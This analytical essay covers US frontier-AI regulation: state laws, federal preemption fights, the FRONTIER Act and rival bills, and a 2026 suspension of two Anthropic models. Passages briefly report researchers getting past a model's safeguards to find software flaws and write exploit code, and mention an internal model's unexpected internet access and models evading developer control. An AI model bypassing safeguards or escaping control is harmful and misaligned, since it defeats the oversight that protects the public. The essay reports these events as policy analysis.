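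A ceiling also needs a defined scope. Illinois could keep its audits if the ceiling covered only incident reporting, but would lose them if it covered every state law on frontier safety, even if Congress had put no federal audit in their place. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar point about airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and also cut federal regulation of them, because it wanted competition to set prices. Congress can therefore choose to leave a field unregulated, but here it named the field rather than banning every state law about aeroplanes.

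*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, proposes that Congress write California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains in its annotated copy. The plan would keep the states' existing protections and give companies one set of rules. But no state could add a duty in response to a new danger, and companies that disliked a proposed rule would have to block it only in Congress, where most bills fail.

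Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts preemption only if Congress first passes a strong federal framework. Even then, federal law could displace state law only on the specific functions the federal government had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk.

The states have offered a narrower exchange. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its whole law if that regime included equivalent audits. These clauses would remove much of the duplication without preemption, but only once a strict enough federal standard exists.

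### The attempts to override the states

The earliest attempt to override state AI laws was a moratorium that Senator Ted Cruz tried to put into a budget bill in 2025. With a few exceptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing any law that regulated AI models or systems in interstate commerce. It included no federal safety rules to replace those laws. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Alvarez (2025), writing for the Center for American Progress.

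That autumn, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's support. Reason (2025) reported that several Republicans objected, including Representatives Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, who saw it as federal overreach. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption. The dispute doesn't follow party lines neatly, since a conservative can want both less regulation and more power for the states.

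Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened those states' access to some federal broadband money. The order included a call for legislation to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. Hochul still signed RAISE later that month.

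In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more moderate draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years but let states continue to regulate how people use AI. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would have replaced state duties with federal ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that these federal duties closely track the three state laws.

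The time limit, or "sunset", would have forced Congress to reconsider preemption. But three years is a long time in AI. A ban starting in January 2027 would have covered the first two years of Illinois's audits. The draft provided for federally supervised auditors, so the harm from losing the state audits would have depended on how soon those auditors started work and how strict they were. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

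In July, Obernolte proposed a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers federal oversight of frontier AI, while the June draft also covered topics such as cybersecurity information sharing. A bill limited to frontier models gives Congress less reason to override state laws on other uses of AI. The push for broader preemption continued in the Senate, where a September draft would have overridden state AI laws.

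By early December the three frontier AI proposals before Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, had moved towards a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a Democratic Congress could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill that lets states set stricter rules.

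### What the courts have decided

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but the president needs a statute or some other legal authority, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid for some reason other than the order itself.

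It could argue that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law changed how farmers elsewhere raised their animals. The Court held that this effect alone did not make the law unconstitutional. But the justices disagreed about how judges should weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, which leaves some room for a new challenge.

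Companies could also object that a state is forcing them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they handled content such as hate speech. An AI developer might make the same objection to a requirement to publish a safety framework. Its case looks weaker, because a framework describes how a company tests its product, and courts usually give states more freedom to require factual information about products.

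As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 is valid. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*, an unsigned explainer, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. A ruling there might settle how far the administration can challenge state AI laws. It would be less relevant to frontier safety, since Colorado first wrote its law to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Illinois's audit requirement may be more likely to be challenged than California's requirement to publish frameworks because it imposes a heavier duty, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

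## The case for a federal law run by a specialised office

Congress could end most of these legal disputes with one statute, because it can either override a state's AI law or expressly leave it in place. Unlike a state legislature, it answers to voters across the country. Developers would also benefit. Introducing the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, Trahan said it would give companies "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

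A statute can also guarantee a public procedure. A federal agency that writes a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and explain its final decision. People harmed by the rule can then ask a judge to strike it down. The public cannot comment on the White House's secret framework.

Supporters also argue that a federal office could know more than any other rule-setter, because it could hire AI specialists and show them classified intelligence. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the annotated copy of OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) agrees that the government's intelligence and weapons expertise are assets. But she points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them for testing models do not yet exist in usable form. Congress would have to both order and fund the work of creating them.

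### The FRONTIER Act step by step

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt so far. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. Including Obernolte, the bill's backers are three Republicans and three Democrats.

The bill uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 training operations. It then sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

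| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a yearly compliance auditor; report on risks from models used internally |
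| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain an IVO |

The dollar figures are totals for the previous 36 months, and a developer must pass both tests to move up a tier. A lab that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were. The state laws have a wider version of the same gap because their revenue threshold is $500 million a year.

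For catastrophic risk, the bill keeps SB 53's thresholds of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by helping people with a weapon in ways that public sources could not, by evading human control, or by acting without meaningful oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Ten unrelated attacks that each caused $200 million in damage would not qualify, because no single incident passes $1 billion. An attack whose only damage was a $5 billion fall in a company's market value would not qualify either, because the bill excludes losses in share value.

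Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, as they do under SB 53. Unlike under SB 53, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for every framework and review them each year. These could cover how a company sets its danger thresholds, which the states leave to the company. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue these requirements, along with rules for licensing IVOs and for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. Frameworks would be due after a year.

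Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could also raise the computing and money thresholds but could not lower them. That seems backwards, because if smaller models became dangerous, only Congress could bring their developers under the law.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the office, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were at imminent risk. The bill defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do, counting theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody has come to harm. If the bill had been law in September, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its internal model's unexpected internet access was a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

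Employees could also report incidents through the same confidential channel, which is open to the public. But the July bill omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, points out that an employee could use the channel and then lose their job. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, since Congress could copy existing statutes, including SB 53.

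Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued. A company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the company's own staff use it. An order could be narrow, such as one that lets hospitals keep using a model while cutting off anonymous customers, or one that allows a release once the developer adds a particular safeguard.

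The Secretary of Commerce would start with a provisional order. Normally the developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too close. Suppose the Secretary serves an order without warning on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

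The government bears the burden of proof at the hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also runs the hearing, which weakens this protection for the developer.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge looks at the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a judge might never look at the evidence. Once there is a final order, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, which must treat the case as urgent. The judge would decide only whether the order was lawful and reasonable, even if he or she would have made a different decision.

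Officials would have good reason to want this speed. If a model were helping someone to spread a pathogen, a month of legal argument could do far more harm than a month of lost sales. The bill also limits the damage from a mistaken order. The Secretary must state in the order what would end it, answer a request to lift it within 14 days, and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill requires publication only of final orders, so the public would be told less than Congress.

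The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by distilling the model into a new one. A developer that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignored one could go to prison for up to ten years.

In exchange for this power, the government would accept emergency orders as the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. The clause's weakness is that it covers only restrictions made on that ground, so an administration that cited espionage instead might still be able to use export controls.

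### The November proposals and the Senate draft

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released the revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stay in force. The July text would have overridden state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The change addresses critics' fear that Congress would cancel working state laws before a federal office was ready to replace them, but it also gives developers less uniformity than Trahan offered in July.

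Three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. Their bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could still set their own safeguards.

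The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Publishing a draft before introducing a bill gives critics time to find mistakes, but the SAFE AI Act would take effect slowly. If the president signed it in March 2027, its 18-month delay means most of its measures would begin in September 2028.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan, citing a September Reuters report, adds that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. They had published no text, and Reuters relied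 largely on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, so the details may have changed.

Under a duty of care, a company that publishes a flawless framework could still break the law if it released a model with an obvious danger that it had made little effort to fix. The law would also need fewer updates than a list of required documents, because what counts as proper care can change with the technology. But developers would not know exactly what the duty required until regulators or judges had decided some cases, and a cautious company might hold back a harmless product in the meantime.

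### Anthropic's draft, in which a judge decides first

On 16 October, Politico published a different plan, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same casualty and damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

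The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had assessed the model. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

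Delay harms different people under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Suppose a dispute over a model takes 30 days to resolve. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can stay off the market meanwhile, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the developer and its customers have lost a month. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available, and if the danger is real, the public is exposed to it for a month. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, but a judge who has to settle technical questions from scratch may well want longer.

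Safety advocates criticised the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now. Others objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research.

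Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been recommending to lawmakers since June. But its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promise four days after the leak.

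Anthropic's June proposal had sounded tougher than its October draft. Khan describes the June proposal as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed. About two days after Anthropic published it, the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models off the market. Hashim thinks that experience explains the October draft, which he reads as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration.

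Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, but that does not make its worry wrong. A vindictive official could use an emergency power meant for stopping dangerous models to punish a company. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without judicial review are hard to justify by the need for speed alone, because a judge could review an order after it took effect. An order that took effect immediately but expired unless a judge approved it within about a week would address both worries better than either text does.

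### OpenAI's blueprint, in which nobody can block a release

The blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June would let developers decide whether to release a model and give the government no power to stop them. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

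CAISI would also work to a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the office would miss more deadlines when it was busy. If CAISI could test four models in a quarter and companies submitted six, two could be released without a finished evaluation. She suggests giving the office a limited extension instead.

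Khan sees some merit in the plan, because no single official would stand between a company and the public. Publicity would also put some pressure on companies, since one that ignored a published government warning would look terrible if things then went wrong. That may be enough for most risks, but it is a poor substitute for a power to block when the risk is catastrophic, because neither bad publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a disaster.

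### Slow legislation

Congress may not act in time, which is the most obvious objection to relying on it. Thune and Klobuchar introduced an earlier AI accountability bill in November 2023, but the U.S. Senate (2024) did not put it on its calendar, the list of bills ready for debate, until December 2024. The day after the Senate did so, five other senators filed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Both bills died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

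The FRONTIER Act moved faster at first, going from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But its sponsors still had to win over the people who decide which bills advance. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that neither Obernolte nor Trahan has a leadership role on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft would not get through the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

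Congress can partly solve the problem of speed by legislating once and letting an office update the details, but the office may also be slow. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write three sets of rules on a less familiar subject.

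### Staff, pay and capture

Members of Congress have not agreed on which office should do the work. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, the June draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis. Khan estimates that the draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget. The FRONTIER Act's July text would give the job to the new Under Secretary instead. It authorises no general budget for the office, only fees to cover the cost of registration, and gives the office no special power to pay experts more. The House Science Committee (2026) considered another option, a Center for AI Security and Innovation.

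Money matters because the office would compete with the labs for the same small pool of people. OpenAI proposes special hiring rules like those Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme, but Khan notes that these speed up hiring without closing the pay gap with the labs. Nearly everyone with the right experience has worked at a frontier lab, and many would expect to go back.

This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture can happen without bribery. An official who hopes to return to a lab may hesitate to block its model, and an office without its own test methods may borrow the industry's. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with developers to create measurements of AI-driven AI research, partly from data the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measurement largely decides what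 counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording.

The FAA, which Anthropic used as its model for a regulator in June, shows how this can go wrong. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software that the agency had not fully understood pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA had far more engineers and experience than CAISI has.

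Capture is still a weak argument for leaving safety to the companies, because the companies have the same interests and would have no official to question them. The greater danger is that an office approves poor standards and people trust them because the government approved them. Khan recommends published test methods, independent checks of those methods, waiting periods before officials can move to a lab, and final control by the public body. She also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could assess them directly instead of relying on assessors the labs pay.

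### Political appointment

An office that can resist pressure from the industry may still give in to the president. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Under Secretary would advise on emergency orders, but the Secretary would decide. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. A president who wanted to punish one lab or protect another could pressure both officials.

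The senators' 2024 bill called for an under secretary nominated by the White House. A Senate confirmation hearing would at least let the public hear the nominee answer questions, although the president could still fire the official after confirmation. The FRONTIER Act relies on other protections, such as written reasons, notice to Congress and eventual court review. These work better against an unjustified order than against a missing one. If the Secretary ignored a dangerous model because its maker was a political ally, there would be no order for a judge to review.

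### The small-government objection

Some conservatives and libertarians object to the office itself, however well it is run, because regulators tend to gain powers and keep them. The FRONTIER Act gives them some grounds for concern. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to build or run a frontier model. This is registration, not licensing, because nothing in the text lets the office reject a developer it dislikes, but a later Congress could add an approval step fairly easily. The power to write minimum requirements for frameworks also has no clear upper limit.

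The sponsors reply that the bill is limited in scope. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares smaller ones "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill's thresholds largely support his claim. Emergency orders also expire unless officials justify them again, which is unusual for a federal power and should appeal to people who distrust regulators.

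Conservatives who mainly want decisions made locally may prefer Maloy's approach, which would set a federal minimum and let Utah go further. Those who want less regulation overall will not, because it would add federal rules to the state ones.

### Where the bills stand

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act is a formal bill with newly published revisions, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and the Senate negotiators have not yet released a text. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

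Once Democrats take over both chambers, Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. A Democratic majority may favour a stronger bill, but most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so sponsors will still need Republican votes. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

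## The case for executive control, and the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

The White House has been sceptical of strict statutory rules but has acted on its own. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, little more than a day after a warning reached the Treasury secretary. No other rule-setter could have acted so quickly or with so little explanation.

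### Intelligence, speed and existing powers

The executive branch already has classified intelligence that states and developers lack. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks, so it may learn which American systems a hostile group is trying to break into.

Officials can also act within hours, while a regulator that must consult the public before writing a rule cannot. The president can reverse a mistaken decision just as quickly.

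Supporters of executive control can also argue that a model able to break into computer networks belongs under existing export controls. The Commerce Department already controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips, and companies that break the rules face criminal penalties. But people can use a closed model over the internet from anywhere, usually without receiving a copy, so customs officers usually have nothing to stop at the border, as they would with a shipment of chips.

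Finally, the government can use a delay to make the public safer. Federal agencies run many of the systems that hackers attack, and they can repair those systems while a dangerous model is withheld. A developer that withholds its own model cannot order anyone else to install a patch.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could make the United States lose its technological edge, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order*. The rejected May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

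A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests. If the model counts, officials get access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together. A bank with early access could find and fix flaws in its software before hackers had a model that could find them.

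The order covers less than the debate about it suggests. Under the text in the Federal Register, the classified tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking might not be covered. The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public might wait after that.

Under section 3(c) of the president's order, the review does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. That provision limits how officials may read one section of the order, but it does not restrict their other powers, including export controls. Under another clause, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer therefore could not have relied on section 3(c) to keep a model online.

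### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through a programme called Glasswing, to a small number of organisations that use it to defend software.

The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to the original Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came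 out.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though he stressed that the hacking abilities of other labs' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

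An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Accounts differ on when the government's 90-minute deadline began. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that the 90 minutes began with the formal letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. The models went offline by about 10 p.m., so on either account Anthropic took hours longer than the government had allowed.

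In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use the models. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's office as well as a customer in Berlin. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

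Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially ones that people use only over the internet. The First Amendment might also be an obstacle, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Anthropic complied and sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after more than 18 days offline. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could keep a model offline for that long without a judge reviewing the evidence.

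### How dangerous the flaw was

Anthropic's main defence is that the bypass gave hackers nothing new. The company tested weaker models and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

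Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. A reporter said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that, according to many experts who had seen the report, other models could do the same.

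On 14 June, security professionals also published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor led the effort. The signatories argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while rivals were advancing rapidly. They wanted the government to base any future rules on scientific tests, write them through a democratic process, and give companies time to fix problems.

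The reported number of signatories varies because signatures kept arriving. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* gives more than 50, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gives more than 120. Corsummit (2026), a little-known site, gives over 300, which could be a later total, but more than 120 is the safer figure.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that defenders had lost the best capabilities available. These claims are in tension, because defenders lost much only if Mythos is far better than other models, which would also have given officials more reason to worry about it. Both claims can still hold if they refer to different models. Amazon's bypass concerned Fable 5, the public model, and by Anthropic's account exposed none of the abilities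 unique to Mythos. Defenders' main loss was Mythos 5, which had gone only to selected organisations. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from American defenders, although officials' doubts about who was on the access list may have been a better one.

The government has argued its position less publicly, since officials mostly spoke anonymously. They told Axios that no other model posed a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. One source familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the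 officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what officials should have done on 12 June, when nobody could be sure what else the bypass might unlock. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend. Continuing the pause became harder to defend as testing went on, unless the government had evidence it did not share.

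### What remains undisclosed

That evidence is the biggest gap. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The government has not said publicly whether a Chinese group used the bypass, or why it was safe to return Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June but not to others. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, the government also has not named the trusted partners or explained how it chose them. Axios did not name the five other companies that called officials. If any were Anthropic's competitors, they had a commercial reason to complain.

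It is also unclear how much the government knew before the launch. An Anthropic source said the company had completed pre-release testing with the government and been approved to launch Fable 5, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Another source told Axios only that officials had not objected. If the first account is right, a developer can pass a government review and still have its model suspended three days after launch.

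### What the suspension gained and cost

Anthropic and the government trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier probably made the public only slightly safer, because if Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, an attacker can use that model instead, and the US government cannot order it offline. Anthropic also reports that CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for a long suspension is weaker.

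The government may have gained more from the promises Anthropic made. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It will quickly tell them about serious bypasses, set up teams to work on shared priorities, and provide computing power for government tests. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses. But Anthropic describes some of these commitments as a continuation of nearly two years of joint work, so they can't all be attributed to the suspension.

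The main harm was that users lost access to the models. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8. American Glasswing organisations lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Many foreign ones lost it for longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes those to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no figure for these extra false alarms, but we can roughly compare them with the suspension, because in both cases users get a weaker model's answer. If the classifier flags an extra share *f* of harmless requests and usage stays constant, it takes 18.5/*f* days for users to lose as many Fable 5 answers to false alarms as they lost in the suspension. That is 1,850 days, or about five years, if the extra share is 1%, and about a year if it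 is 5%.

Fable 5 is unlikely to stay in heavy use for five years, so the suspension disrupted users' work more than the classifier will, unless the classifier's extra rate of blocking is several per cent. That comparison averages over all users, but the classifier is most likely to block people who are checking code for flaws, and their work makes other people's software safer.

Based on the public evidence, the suspension led to a fix for a minor flaw and some useful promises, but at considerable cost. Proof that a foreign group had used the bypass for something serious would change that judgement, but outsiders cannot check whether such proof exists.

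### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

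This was a much gentler intervention than the one against Anthropic. Officials asked before the model was public, so nobody lost a tool already in use, and the 12-day delay was shorter than the review in the June order. But OpenAI was answering a request from a government that had just shut down a competitor's best models. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. According to PYMNTS, he called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve.

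### The unpublished August framework

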